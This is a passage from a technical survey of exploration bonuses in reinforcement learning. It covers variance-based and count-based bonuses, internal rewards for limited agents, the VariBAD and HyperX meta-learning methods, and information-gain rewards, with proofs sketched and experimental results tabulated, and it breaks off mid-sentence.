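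$$\beta_R=\frac{1}{\sqrt\rho},\qquad \beta_P=\frac{\gamma S}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt\rho}.$$

An environment with S states and A actions has SA state–action pairs, each with two error bounds that might fail. If the agent replans at most SA times, its values are optimistic throughout with probability at least 1 − 2S²A²ρ.

To limit replanning, the proof uses a slightly different agent that computes a new plan only when a state-action pair becomes "known", meaning that the agent has tried it C(s, a) times. Sorg and colleagues define C(s, a) as the number of tries after which the bonus stays below a small threshold with high probability. This number depends on the prior.

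The rest follows from a general result of Strehl, Li and Littman (2012). While the agent stays among known pairs, its model is accurate, so its optimistic plan really is nearly as good as it looks. If its plan has a fair chance of leading to an unknown pair, the agent will soon try one, and it can do that only ΣC(s, a) times before everything is known. With probability at least 1 − 4δ, the agent therefore follows a policy within 4ε of the optimum for the true MDP, apart from a limited number of steps. That number is at most a constant times

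$$\ln\frac{1}{\epsilon(1-\gamma)}\cdot\ln\frac1\delta\cdot\frac{1}{\epsilon(1-\gamma)^2}\cdot\sum_{s,a}C(s,a).$$

How useful this is depends very much on C. Suppose the agent starts with no structure in its beliefs and keeps a separate table of counts for each pair, as in the simplest BAMDP. Substituting the required thresholds into the formula that Sorg and colleagues give for this case yields

$$C(s,a)=\frac{32\,\gamma^2S^4A^2}{\delta\,\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^6}.$$

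With five states, two actions, γ = 0.95 and ε = δ = 0.1, the bound is about 5 × 10¹⁵ tries for each state-action pair, which is impractically large even though the bound is polynomial. If the agent knows that its world is deterministic, one try per pair is enough, because afterwards it can rule out every MDP with a different outcome. All ten pairs then need at most ten tries in total. So the bound is a poor forecast of learning time, but it shows how much a good prior can reduce the number of tries needed.

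The theorem assumes that experience with one pair never increases the number of tries another pair requires. This is trivially true if the agent's beliefs about different pairs are independent, and Sorg and colleagues expect it to be reasonable for many correlated priors too. The bonus can still rise for some pairs. In a cave with hidden pits, a breeze can make the agent less sure about the next square, but one step into that square still shows whether it has a pit. The assumption could fail if an agent is nearly certain that a corridor is dry and then learns from a sign that the floor is icy. On a dry floor, one try of each move would have been enough to learn where it leads, but the agent now needs many tries to estimate how often it slips.

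The probabilities in the theorem also refer to environments drawn from the agent's prior. If the designer supplies a bad prior, the theorem gives no guarantee about the agent's actual environment.

### Counting visits instead

Simpler bonuses depend only on how often the agent has tried an action in a state. Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, analyse MBIE-EB, whose bonus is β/√n after n tries. Its agent plans with the observed frequencies of each transition, which nearly match the transition probabilities in the mean MDP of an agent that keeps a table of counts.

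For such an agent, the variance bonus also shrinks at this rate. Its transition term is

$$\sqrt{\sum_{s'}\sigma^2_{P_b(s'\mid s,a)}}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{s'}P_b(s'\mid s,a)\,(1-P_b(s'\mid s,a))}{n+1}}\;\le\;\frac{1}{\sqrt{n+1}},$$

if n includes the prior's initial counts. Sorg and colleagues say that they have in effect derived MBIE-EB again by Bayesian methods. Their version is slightly tighter because it also takes account of which outcomes the agent has seen: an action that has nearly always led to the same state earns a smaller bonus than one with scattered outcomes.

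Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, use a bonus of β/(1 + n), where n again includes the prior's counts. This falls much faster than a bonus proportional to 1/√n. After 100 tries, 1/√n is 0.1 while 1/n is 0.01. Both methods have proofs, but they compare the agent with different optima.

MBIE-EB's guarantee is relative to the best policy for the true MDP. An average over n random samples typically differs from the true mean by an amount proportional to 1/√n, so the bonus has to be at least that large to offset an underestimate. Kolter and Ng prove this with an example that has two options, one with a known payoff and another with a random payoff that is slightly better on average. If the random option starts with a run of poor results, the agent underestimates it, and a bonus that shrinks faster than 1/√n may be too small to make the agent try it again.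 They show that for any such bonus there is an MDP in which, with probability above 0.15, the agent stays suboptimal for an unlimited number of steps.

Their own guarantee refers to the Bayes-optimal policy, which has to do well only on average over the prior. To match it, a bonus needs to cover only what the agent could gain by learning more. That gain is small once the agent has many observations, because one more observation changes the predicted probabilities by at most 2/(1 + n) in total. Kolter and Ng set β to 2H², where H is the number of steps the agent plans ahead, and show that the agent is within ε of the Bayes-optimal policy on all but

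$$O\!\left(\frac{SA\,H^6}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{SA}{\delta}\right)$$

steps. The usual bounds for the true MDP grow as S²AH⁶/ε³. Kolter and Ng point out that the comparison isn't like for like, since a Bayes-optimal agent may itself settle for the worse of two options when further tests would cost more than it expects to gain from them.

The theorem for the variance bonus, like the one for MBIE-EB, refers to the true MDP, although Sorg and colleagues present the bonus as an approximation to Bayesian planning. An agent with a bonus as large as the theorem requires would explore far more than a Bayes-optimal one. In the example with five states, β_P is more than 4,000, although no task reward exceeds 1. Sorg writes in his thesis that the best coefficient in practice tends to be much smaller than the one in the theorem, and this holds for the count-based bonuses too. The proofs therefore do not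 cover the agents that do well in experiments.

### Tests in a chain and in a cave

In two experiments, Sorg and colleagues gave every method they ran the same prior and had it update its beliefs correctly, so that any difference between methods would come from how they planned. They tuned the coefficient of each bonus separately for each result.

The first environment is a chain of five states. One action moves the agent forward along the chain and gives a reward of 1 if the agent is already at the end. The other sends it back to the start and gives a reward of 0.2. With probability 0.2, the agent slips and gets the result of the other action. The best policy is always to go forward, but an agent that stops exploring too soon will settle for the small immediate reward.

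The table gives the total reward over the first 1,000 steps, averaged over 500 runs, with the two rewards counted as 10 and 2. Under the tied prior, the agent knows everything except a single slip probability. Under the semi-tied prior, each action has its own unknown slip probability. Under the full prior, the agent must learn the transitions for every state and action separately. An agent that knew the rules from the start would score 3,677.

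| Method | Full prior | Semi-tied prior | Tied prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance bonus | 3,465 | 3,637 | 3,645 |
| 1/√n bonus | 3,462 | 3,642 | 3,645 |
| 1/n bonus | 3,430 | 3,642 | 3,645 |
| Mean MDP, no bonus | 3,078 | 3,257 | 3,642 |
| BOSS | 3,003 | 3,651 | 3,657 |
| BEETLE | 1,754 | 3,648 | 3,650 |

BEETLE approximates Bayesian planning directly by compressing the set of hyper-states, and its scores come from earlier publications. BOSS draws K complete MDPs from the agent's belief and lets the planner choose, in each state, which one to follow. With the full prior, each of the three bonuses added at least 350 to the mean-MDP agent's score. The standard errors were between 20 and 50, so the three bonuses performed about equally, as the theory predicts for a prior without structure. The tied and semi-tied priors made the problem too easy to separate the methods, except that the plain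 mean-MDP agent fell behind with the semi-tied prior.

The second environment, *Hunt the Wumpus*, has a highly structured prior. The agent explores a cave of 4 × 4 squares. A monster, the wumpus, is in one of the 15 squares other than the start, and each square has a 20% chance of containing a pit. Walking into either kills the agent. The agent notices a stench next to the wumpus and a breeze next to a pit, but cannot tell which direction they come from. It has one arrow, which flies the length of the cave in a straight line. Killing the wumpus earns a reward of 1, missing it ends the episode with a reward of 0, and every other step gives a reward of −0.01. Each episode takes place in a new cave, so what the agent learns by dying in one cave doesn't help it in the next.

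| Method | Tuned parameter | Task reward per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Variance bonus | β_P = 0.24 | 0.508 |
| 1/n bonus | β = 0.012 | 0.293 |
| 1/√n bonus | β = 0.012 | 0.291 |
| Mean MDP, no bonus | none | 0.266 |
| BOSS | K = 20 | 0.183 |

Each score is an average over 500 episodes, and most episodes end with a payoff near 0 or 1, so chance alone can produce differences of a few hundredths. The variance bonus leads by far more than that, but the gap between the count-based bonuses and no bonus is small enough that it could be due to chance.

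The agents' behaviour explains the scores. BOSS turns and shoots straight away because at least one of its 20 sampled caves almost always has the wumpus in the line of fire, and the planner acts as if it could choose to be in that cave. The arrow covers three of the 15 possible squares, so it hits about one time in five, which fits the score of 0.183. The mean-MDP agent walks in a straight line until it feels a breeze. Then it usually shoots towards the largest unexplored area, unless it happens to have worked out where the wumpus is.

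The agents with count-based bonuses do almost the same, since their best coefficient is barely above the penalty for a step. With larger coefficients, Sorg and colleagues found that the 1/√n agent did extremely badly and spent most of its time on safe actions such as turning in circles. The agent earns a high count-based bonus for turning in a square where it has rarely turned before, although it knows exactly what will happen. The variance bonus for turning is zero, and the agent with that bonus did well over a wide range of coefficients.

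The variance agent instead takes calculated risks. In one cave discussed in Sorg's thesis, the agent can enter three new squares, two with a 31% chance of a pit and one with an 86% chance. If surviving and falling were the only outcomes, the tuned bonus would be about 0.16 for each of the safer squares and 0.12 for the dangerous one. Most of the agent's caution therefore comes from the task reward, because an agent that falls into a pit can no longer shoot the wumpus. The bonus gives the agent a reason to enter a new square, and combined with the task reward it leads the agent to choose one of the safer ones.

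After it has found the wumpus, this agent still sometimes makes the mistake of locating a few more pits, which no longer matter for the shot. It does this because the bonus depends only on how uncertain the agent is, not on whether the information is useful.

The cave also shows a weakness in the theorem, which limits only the number of steps on which the agent's policy is far from the best one available from its current state. Walking into a pit counts as only one such step, because once the agent is dead, every policy is equally good. An agent could therefore die in every episode and still satisfy the bound, so the evidence that the variance bonus is suitable for dangerous places comes from this one experiment, in which the agent had the correct prior and a tuned coefficient.

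### A different reward for a limited agent

The variance agent earns more task reward than the mean-MDP agent even though it is maximizing something else. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that this should be expected of agents with limitations. A reward function normally does two jobs: the designer uses it to judge the agent, and the agent uses it to choose its actions. Nothing requires the same function to do both. The designer can look for the reward R that leads to the most task reward:

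$$R^*=\arg\max_{R\in\mathcal R}\;\mathbb E\big[\,U(h)\;\big|\;h\sim M\langle G(R)\rangle\,\big].$$

Here G(R) is the agent when it maximizes R, M is the environment, h is the history that results when the agent acts there, and U(h) is the total task reward in that history. If the set 𝓡 of candidates includes the task reward, the best candidate cannot do worse than the task reward. Whether it does better depends on the agent. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limitations would gain nothing from a different reward, because it would already do as well as possible with the task reward.

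Their main experiment varies one limitation, the number of steps an agent can plan ahead. A bird lives in a grid of three dead-end corridors, each three squares long. There is always one worm at the end of a corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new one appears at the end of another. The task reward is 1 for each worm. From some squares the bird has to plan eight steps ahead to see that it can reach the worm, and a bird that plans fewer steps has no reason to prefer any direction. Sorg and colleagues added a reward for actions the bird has not recently taken in its current square, and searched for the best weights at each planning depth.

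A bird that couldn't plan at all gained nothing from the extra reward, and neither did one that could plan eight or more steps ahead. Birds between these extremes gained a lot. In some cases, a bird with the best reward did at least as well as one that planned two steps further and maximized worms alone.

The effect was even greater in a second experiment, where the bird could plan any number of steps ahead but couldn't see the worm until it was on the same square. The bird also treated what it currently saw as the complete state, so it couldn't remember which corridors it had checked. When it maximized worms eaten, it ate about one every 116,000 steps, while random movement produced about one every 170. The best combined reward, which gave recency a weight of 0.989 and eating a weight of only 0.147, produced one every 13. A bird that kept a proper belief about the worm's location and planned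 with it needed no extra reward, and ate a worm about every nine steps.

Singh, Lewis and colleagues explain in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that the bird gets stuck where it has found worms before, because its model predicts worms there, and that the reward for novelty makes it move on.

Singh and colleagues describe a similar effect in an agent that learns by trial and error to get food out of boxes. They tested 54,000 reward functions and scored each by how much food the agent ate in its lifetime. The best one also favoured opening boxes over doing nothing, even in a version where the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the agent's life. By the time food appeared, the agent had practised opening boxes many times. They argue that rewards that leave the optimal policy unchanged are of limited use to such an agent, because its life is too short to learn that policy.

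The recency reward depends on the agent's history, not on a belief, but the same argument applies to the variance bonus. There, the agent's limitation is its fixed belief in the mean MDP. Sorg also interprets the bonus in MBIE-EB this way, although MBIE-EB's inventors did not think of their agent as a simplified Bayesian one.

On this view, the right reward depends on what the agent is bad at. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* describes another bird, whose world included a dark room where it could not tell squares apart and so could never learn to predict its own movements. The best reward included a heavy penalty for places where the bird's model kept making errors. With this reward, the bird avoided the room and ate 0.0895 worms per step rather than 0.0138. A reward for seeking out whatever it could not predict would have drawn it into the room. Similarly, a designer can make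 an agent cautious by subtracting the uncertainty in a variance-based reward instead of adding it.

The main practical difficulty is finding the reward. The designers in these experiments could simulate each environment thousands of times and keep the reward that worked best, which is also how Sorg and colleagues chose the coefficients for the wumpus hunt. A designer who could do that in a real application might not need the agent to explore at all. Rounded weights based on the dark room and a windy version of the grid did almost as well in each environment as weights tuned for it, which is some evidence that a reward can be reused. But Sorg and colleagues call this evidence small and preliminary, and the two environments were very similar.

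*On Learning Intrinsic Rewards* notes that exhaustive search over reward functions does not scale. One alternative is to let the agent adjust its own reward as it acts. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010) do this in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* by repeatedly changing the reward function's weights in the direction that appears to increase the task reward. The computation at each step is proportional to what the agent already uses for planning, and the designer doesn't have to simulate the environment beforehand.

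## Rewarding new combinations of state and belief: HyperX by Zintgraf and colleagues

An agent with the variance bonus needs a prior, an exact Bayesian update and a planner that can solve the mean MDP. A designer can supply all three for a cave of 16 squares. But for a simulated robot with many joints, even a sensible prior is hard to write down, and neither the update nor the planning would be feasible.

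*Meta-reinforcement learning* lets the agent learn substitutes for all three. The designer chooses a distribution p(M) over related tasks, each an MDP with its own rewards or transitions, and trains a single policy on tasks drawn from it. The agent does not know which task it faces, and in the version relevant here, its score counts from the first step, while it is still finding out. To score well, it must learn how to explore a new task and use what it discovers. The distribution p(M) takes the place of the prior, so the highest possible average score is that of the Bayes-optimal policy.

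### Exploring a task, and exploring ways to explore

Zintgraf, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such an agent has two exploration problems. Their example is a treasure that lies in tall grass somewhere on a circle around a mountain. The agent starts at the edge of the circle and has 100 steps. It can walk round the circle until it finds the treasure, or climb the mountain, see the treasure from the top and go straight there.

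The agent loses about 5 points per step on the grass and up to 5.5 on the mountain, and earns 10 per step at the treasure. I roughly calculate that an agent at full speed needs 25 to 30 steps on average to find the treasure by circling, and fewer than 20 by going over the mountain. Each step saved is worth about 15 points, which easily outweighs the extra penalty for climbing.

*Task-exploration* is what the agent does within one such episode, either circling or climbing. *Meta-exploration* happens over the whole of training, during which the agent has to try both strategies often enough to learn which one yields more reward. Climbing yields more only once the agent can interpret the coordinates it sees from the top and walk to them. Until then, climbing lowers its reward, so an agent that learns from its rewards will learn to avoid the mountain.

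Points lost during meta-exploration don't matter, however, because only performance after training counts. So a designer can distort the reward during training, as long as the distortion is gone by the end. Zintgraf and colleagues' method, HyperX, does this with two bonuses that depend on the agent's learned belief.

### VariBAD: learning to hold a belief

That belief comes from an earlier method, which Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019) introduced in *VariBAD*. It describes each task by a short vector m, whose meaning nobody specifies in advance, and trains three neural networks:

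- The encoder reads the states, actions and rewards so far, written τ₍:t₎, and outputs a normal distribution q(m | τ₍:t₎). Its mean and variance are the agent's approximate belief.
- The decoder takes a sample of m together with a state and an action, and predicts the reward and the next state.
- The policy takes the current state and the belief, and chooses an action.

The encoder and decoder learn together by maximising, at every step t of an episode that ends at step H,

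$$\mathbb E_{q(m\mid\tau_{:t})}\big[\log p(\tau_{:H}\mid m)\big]-D\big(q(m\mid\tau_{:t})\,\big\Vert\,q(m\mid\tau_{:t-1})\big).$$

The first term is high when the decoder can predict the whole episode, including the steps after t. The later steps are already recorded during training, but the encoder receives only the steps up to t. The encoder therefore does best when q covers the tasks that still fit the evidence. The second term penalises any change in the belief that doesn't improve the predictions. Before the first observation, q is a standard normal distribution.

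After training, the agent no longer needs the decoder. It updates its belief by passing each new observation through the encoder, with no explicit use of Bayes' rule and no planning.

Zintgraf and colleagues tested VariBAD on a 5 × 5 grid with a hidden goal, giving the agent several attempts of 15 steps each. They compared it with posterior sampling, a common shortcut in which the agent picks a possible goal at random from its belief, walks straight to it, and picks another if it was wrong. Posterior sampling revisits many squares and took six attempts to match an agent that knew the goal from the start. The Bayes-optimal search did so from the second attempt and VariBAD from the third.

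On running and walking tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, only VariBAD and RL² adapted within their first attempt. RL² uses a recurrent policy network that keeps its own memory and has no explicit belief. PEARL, which resembles posterior sampling, started to do well only in its third attempt. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes VariBAD as a combination of the two, with RL²'s memory and PEARL's explicit uncertainty. VariBAD has no formal guarantees, though. On a task unlike those in training, the encoder's belief may be wrong, and the policy may respond poorly to it.

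VariBAD's reward is the task reward averaged over the belief after the step, so it passes the linearity test and is not belief-based in the narrower sense. Training doesn't require computing this average, because the agent receives the actual reward of its current task, and these rewards average out to the same value when tasks are drawn from p(M). A badly trained encoder gives the policy poor information in both methods, but it distorts the reward only in HyperX.

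### A bonus for new hyper-states

HyperX's novelty bonus rewards the agent for reaching hyper-states, which are pairs of state and belief, that it has rarely visited. In a small problem, a designer could count visits to each pair. In HyperX, the belief is a list of real numbers that almost never repeats exactly, so a count would make almost every pair look new.

*Random network distillation* replaces the count with a prediction error. The designer creates a neural network g with random weights and never trains it, so that it turns each input into an arbitrary but fixed output. A second network f learns to reproduce g's output on the hyper-states the agent has visited so far. It becomes accurate for inputs like those it has practised on and stays inaccurate for others, which makes

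$$r^{\text{hyper}}(s,b)=\lVert f(s,b)-g(s,b)\rVert^2$$

small for familiar hyper-states and large for new ones.

HyperX rewards new combinations of state and belief because the best behaviour in a state can depend on the task. An agent may have visited a state many times before learning what its task is, but never afterwards. A bonus for new states alone would be low there even after the agent learns its task. The novelty bonus in HyperX would be high when the agent first returns with that knowledge, which gives it a reason to find out what the state is worth in that task. Different ways of exploring also lead to different beliefs in the same state, so the bonus encourages the agent to try them.

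The value of this bonus for a given belief depends on what the agent has done during training, so the bonus can favour certainty at one time and uncertainty at another. We therefore cannot use Jensen's inequality to determine which it favours. Unlike the variance bonus, this bonus may be highest when the agent has learned everything about its task.

### A bonus for errors in the belief model

Rewarding novel beliefs is useful only if the beliefs carry information about the task, and early in training they don't. On the treasure mountain, an untrained encoder doesn't encode the coordinates visible from the top. The agent's belief there is much the same wherever the treasure is, so after a few visits the hyper-state is no longer novel and the bonus fades. The agent then avoids the mountain because of the penalty, and the encoder never gets the data it needs to learn to encode the coordinates.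 In the experiments, agents with only the novelty bonus always ended up circling.

HyperX therefore also rewards the agent for reaching places where the decoder makes mistakes:

$$r^{\text{error}}=-\mathbb E_{q(m\mid\tau_{:t})}\big[\log p(r_t\mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1},s_t,m)+\log p(s_t\mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1},m)\big].$$

This differs from a reward for surprise because the encoder has already received the reward r_t and state s_t that the decoder must reproduce. A good belief model could incorporate an unexpected discovery immediately and predict it correctly. A large error suggests that the model has not yet learned to record or use this sort of evidence, and revisiting the place provides more training data.

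The agent learned to climb the mountain in seven out of ten runs with the error bonus alone, and in all ten with both bonuses. One likely reason for the failures is that the error bonus fades as the belief model improves, leaving nothing to encourage the agent to try different ways of using its belief. VariBAD, RL² and a version of VariBAD with a bonus for new states all learned only to circle. So did a method by Humplik and colleagues that uses the treasure's true position to train the belief.

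The full reward during training is

$$r_t+\lambda_h\,r^{\text{hyper}}+\lambda_e\,r^{\text{error}}.$$

Zintgraf and colleagues anneal the two weights, lowering them towards zero as training goes on. One stage of the mountain experiment shows why this matters. The agent first circled, then discovered the top of the mountain and stayed there because the error bonus was high, and its task reward fell. It learned to climb, look and go to the treasure only later.

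In principle the bonuses should fade without any annealing, as hyper-states become familiar and predictions accurate. In practice the networks are never perfect, and if a task's outcomes are partly random, some prediction error will remain however good the belief is. Zintgraf and colleagues also divide the bonuses by a running estimate of their standard deviation, which can prop up a shrinking bonus. Annealing makes sure that the final policy maximises task reward alone, although the designer has to choose a suitable schedule. (Some bonuses provably leave the best policy unchanged and so don't need one.)

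### An exact belief is not enough

The most informative experiment uses a simulated two-legged robot, the half-cheetah, that must run either forwards or backwards and does not know which. In the usual version, HalfCheetahDir, its reward from the start is its speed in the correct direction. In the sparse version, it gets this reward only when it is more than 5 units from its starting point, and it gets only a small penalty for effort when it is closer. The robot has 200 steps, and its best strategy is to run 5 units in one direction, check the reward, and turn round if that was the wrong way.

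HyperX scored 819.6. Six earlier methods, VariBAD and RL² among them, scored between −1.1 and −0.1. (Three of those, including PEARL, were not designed to adapt within a single episode, so the comparison is harsh on them.)

The robot's belief is simple enough to write down. It starts at even odds between two directions, and a single reward from outside the central region makes the robot certain of one or the other. Zintgraf and colleagues could therefore train an agent with different bonuses while giving it the exact belief at every step, so the agent did not have to learn the belief.

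| Bonus during training | Task reward with exact beliefs |
|---|---|
| None | −3.0 |
| Novelty of the belief | −3.6 |
| Novelty of the state | 639 |
| Novelty of state and belief together | 824 |

Without a bonus, an agent that moves at random rarely gets 5 units away. It receives almost nothing but the penalty for effort, so it learns to move less. A bonus for new beliefs doesn't help, because the belief stays the same until the agent leaves the central region, so the bonus doesn't encourage it to leave.

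A bonus for new states draws the agent outwards. But after running the wrong way, an agent trained with this bonus often went back into the central region and stopped there. It already knew the positions on the far side from other episodes, so the bonus gave it no extra reason to go on. If the bonus is instead for new combinations of state and belief, those positions count as new again once the agent knows it should run towards them.

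An exact belief is therefore not enough to produce exploration during training. The Bayes-optimal policy needs no bonus, but the theory doesn't describe how an agent finds that policy. A planner with the same exact belief and a model of each task could plan the run to the boundary before taking a step, but an agent that learns by trial and error has to make the run by accident before it can learn that the run leads to reward.

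Fellows and colleagues prove that earlier model-free Bayesian methods, which learn values without a model of the transitions, optimise an approximation whose best policy can be arbitrarily far from Bayes-optimal. The half-cheetah with exact beliefs, by contrast, has the right objective but still fails. Its bonus, like the variance bonus, makes up for a limitation of the agent, but the limitation is in how the agent learns rather than how it plans.

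When the agent also has to learn its belief, it needs both bonuses. It scored 462 with only the bonus for novel pairs of state and belief, −0.7 with only the error bonus, and 819.6 with both. The method of Humplik and colleagues, which learns its belief from the true task labels, scored 840 with the novelty bonus and only slightly more, 850, with both. So the error bonus seems to matter mainly when the belief model has to learn from data gathered by the agent's own behaviour.

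The reward from MetaCURE, an earlier method, can also replace the error bonus. It rewards the agent for learning which task it is in, measured using the true task labels. VariBAD scored −0.3 with this reward alone, because the reward only led the robot as far as the boundary. It scored 811 when the reward was combined with novelty of the state-belief pair, and 548 when it was combined with novelty of the state.

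RL² has no explicit belief, so Zintgraf and colleagues used its internal memory as a substitute. It scored 477 when rewarded for new combinations of state and memory, only slightly more than the 463 it scored when rewarded for new states alone.

### Where the bonuses helped and where they did not

A grid with three connected rooms shows the same effect over several stages. The middle room contains a goal worth 1 point per step. Reaching it unlocks a goal worth 10 in one of the outer rooms, and reaching that one unlocks a third, worth 100, back in the middle room. The agent loses 0.1 points for each step spent anywhere else, and it sees only its own position.

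VariBAD learned to find the first goal and stay there. With a bonus for new states, it went on to the second goal but never found the third, because it had already explored the middle room. HyperX found all three. The agent's belief had changed after the second goal, so the middle room again offered new combinations of state and belief. These results come from three runs per method.

Zintgraf and colleagues also tested a simulated four-legged robot that must find a hidden goal up to 3 units away and receives useful feedback only within 1 unit of it. The best strategy is to spiral outwards from the start. HyperX sometimes learned to spiral, and it reached the goal more often than VariBAD, which could also spiral, but less efficiently. RL² and PEARL learned to reach only the nearer goals. Success in the sixth episode depended on how well the agent had explored in the earlier ones.

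In both robot tests, the novelty bonus depended only on the robot's position and the belief, not on details such as joint angles. The designers had in effect chosen which part of the state was worth exploring. Performance was also sensitive to some settings of the random networks. On the half-cheetah, raising the scale of g's initial weights from 10 to 15 gave a score of 533, and a much higher learning rate gave 108. Most other changes had little effect.

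On several standard benchmarks the bonuses were unnecessary. In Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, VariBAD and HyperX both succeeded every time at reaching and pushing, even with sparse rewards. When the four-legged robot received feedback everywhere, VariBAD scored −123 and HyperX −127. VariBAD could also already solve a sparse navigation task on a plane. (The paper's text and a figure caption disagree about which method ended slightly ahead there.)

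Picking up an object and placing it elsewhere was harder. With detailed rewards, HyperX succeeded 43% of the time and VariBAD 29%. These rates reflect nine successful training runs out of 20 for HyperX and six for VariBAD, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With sparse rewards, only one run in 20 learned anything with either method. Zintgraf and colleagues suspect that the episodes were too short for enough exploration. The bonuses therefore help most when the agent can reach useful experience but would otherwise have no incentive to seek it.

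### What later work kept and changed

Recent methods still use a learned belief. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) notes that the exact posterior is generally intractable in complex settings, and that an important class of current methods uses an encoder in its place. *VariBASed* (2026) also keeps a learned belief and combines it with a planner that simulates possible futures. Planning could reduce the need for bonuses on a problem like the half-cheetah, where the planner can discover the value of a long run by simulating it. It would help less on the treasure mountain until the model had learned what the agent can see from the top.

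In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) combine meta-reinforcement learning with a policy that learns to pursue many possible goals without any task reward. They keep a bonus for prediction errors in the network that identifies the environment, which they call a core idea of meta-reinforcement learning, citing HyperX and MetaCURE. But they replace the novelty bonus from random network distillation with an *episodic* one, which resets whenever the agent starts a new task. The episodic bonus still rewards the agent for exploring a new task, when a bonus that compares each state with everything in training would have mostly faded.

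They do not anneal this bonus away either. During training they vary a weight α on exploration and give its current value to the policy as an input, so a user can adjust it later. In a grid with sparse hidden rewards, a policy that explored for the first few of six episodes and then switched to exploiting did better than one that never explored. With a robot arm, the exploring policy kept reaching new parts of the table, but the method still failed on all five types of manipulation task it had not trained on. The adjustable weight also leaves the user to decide how much exploration is worthwhile, which is the decision that VariBAD and HyperX try to teach the agent to make.

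*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) gives a reason to keep beliefs in the novelty bonus. It notes that two common episodic bonuses compute novelty from raw observations, although a summary of the agent's history is what matters in a partially observable environment. HyperX's three rooms are a clear example, since the middle room looks identical before and after the second goal. The episodic bonus of Grigsby and colleagues uses features of single time steps, so the same objection may apply to it.

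Zhang and Qian (2025) criticize the belief model more directly in *Learning Task Belief Similarity with Latent Dynamics for Meta-Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that an encoder has little to learn from when it must predict rewards that are almost always zero, and that methods like HyperX ignore what tasks have in common. Their method, SimBelief, adds a second belief that places two tasks close together if they have similar rewards and transitions, and if similar actions lead from one state to the next. A success in one task can then help the agent in similar ones. SimBelief also keeps a VariBAD-style belief, because the second belief loses details of the specific task.

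SimBelief did better than HyperX and VariBAD on six sparse-reward tasks, including pushing and placing objects with a robot arm. The evidence comes from three runs per task, and some of the gain may come from the learning algorithm rather than the belief. SimBelief uses soft actor-critic, which reuses old experience, while HyperX learns only from recent experience. In the VariBAD experiments, PEARL, which also uses soft actor-critic, slightly outscored an agent that knew the task, and Zintgraf and colleagues thought the difference in algorithms probably explained this.

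*Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) argues that an agent can learn to explore without an exploration bonus, by maximising reward alone, if tasks share a recurring structure and the agent has a memory. This fits the standard benchmarks, where VariBAD explored well without one. Both conditions also hold in the sparse half-cheetah task, but VariBAD fails there because it rarely receives a reward to learn from.

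*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) trains language models to search for information over several attempts, with the option of ignoring rewards from attempts designated for exploration. Exploring then benefits the model only if it improves the results of later attempts. This would remove the immediate penalty for climbing a mountain, but it would not help an agent whose later attempts also earn nothing.

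Researchers have also applied random network distillation to language models. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) reports that adding a novelty bonus directly to the reward made a model worse. Giving the bonus only to separate explorer models raised the average score on five sets of mathematics problems from 45.6 to 48.9, while ordinary training for four times as many steps reached 47.3. Like annealing, this method keeps the bonus out of the final model's objective.

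## Rewarding information gain, and when a bonus leaves the best behaviour unchanged

HyperX rewards novelty and prediction errors, which are indirect signs that there is something to learn. A designer can also reward learning itself, by measuring how much each observation changes the agent's belief about the rules of its environment. This is called *information gain*, and there are two common ways to measure it. One is the fall in entropy, H(b) − H(b′). The other is D(b′‖b), the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new belief from the old. If θ stands for one possible set of rules, the two are equal when averaged over the observations the agent expects, because its expected new belief is its old one:

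$$\mathbb E[D(b'\Vert b)]=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_\theta b'(\theta)\log_2 b'(\theta)\Big]-\sum_\theta \mathbb E[b'(\theta)]\log_2 b(\theta)=H(b)-\mathbb E[H(b')].$$

They can differ for a single observation, even in sign. Suppose a lever pays out on either 80% or 20% of pulls, and the agent initially considers both rates equally likely. The agent pulls twice and wins only the first time.

| Pull | Belief that the lever pays 80% of the time | Fall in entropy (bits) | Divergence (bits) |
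|---|---|---|---|
| Pays | 0.5 → 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Does not pay | 0.8 → 0.5 | −0.28 | 0.32 |
| Total | 0.5 → 0.5 | 0 | 0.60 |

With the divergence as its reward, the agent has earned 0.60 bits by the time it returns to its original belief. Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Planning to Be Surprised*, show the same effect in a simulation with 1,000 random samples. The sum of the step-by-step divergences rose steadily, while the divergence of the current belief from the original one went up and down. They conclude that these gains are additive only in expectation, so an agent can treat them as ordinary rewards only when planning ahead.

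If the agent considers finitely many sets of rules, the expected total of its divergence rewards is at most the entropy of its initial beliefs, which is 1 bit for the lever. For a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1, the expected total has no such limit, and Sun and colleagues show that it grows with the logarithm of the number of flips.

Both results assume that the agent's model is correct. If the lever actually alternates between paying and not paying, the agent's belief moves between 0.5 and 0.8 forever, and the agent earns 0.60 bits for every two pulls. If its reward were the fall in entropy instead, the rewards from every two pulls would sum to zero.

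An agent that wants to learn as much as possible in a fixed number of steps also has to think about where its actions lead. If g(a | h) is the expected information gain from action a after history h, the best total over τ steps satisfies

$$q_\tau(h,a)=g(a\mid h)+\mathbb E_o\Big[\max_{a'}q_{\tau-1}(hao,a')\Big].$$

The second term can make it worthwhile to walk down a dull corridor to reach an unexplored room. But with five actions and five possible observations, looking ten steps ahead means examining about 10¹⁴ sequences. For finite MDPs, Sun and colleagues approximate the answer by solving a series of ordinary planning problems.

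### VIME: information gain for simulated robots

Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, apply the idea to robots with continuous movements. They add the information gain to the task reward after each step, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm maximises the sum

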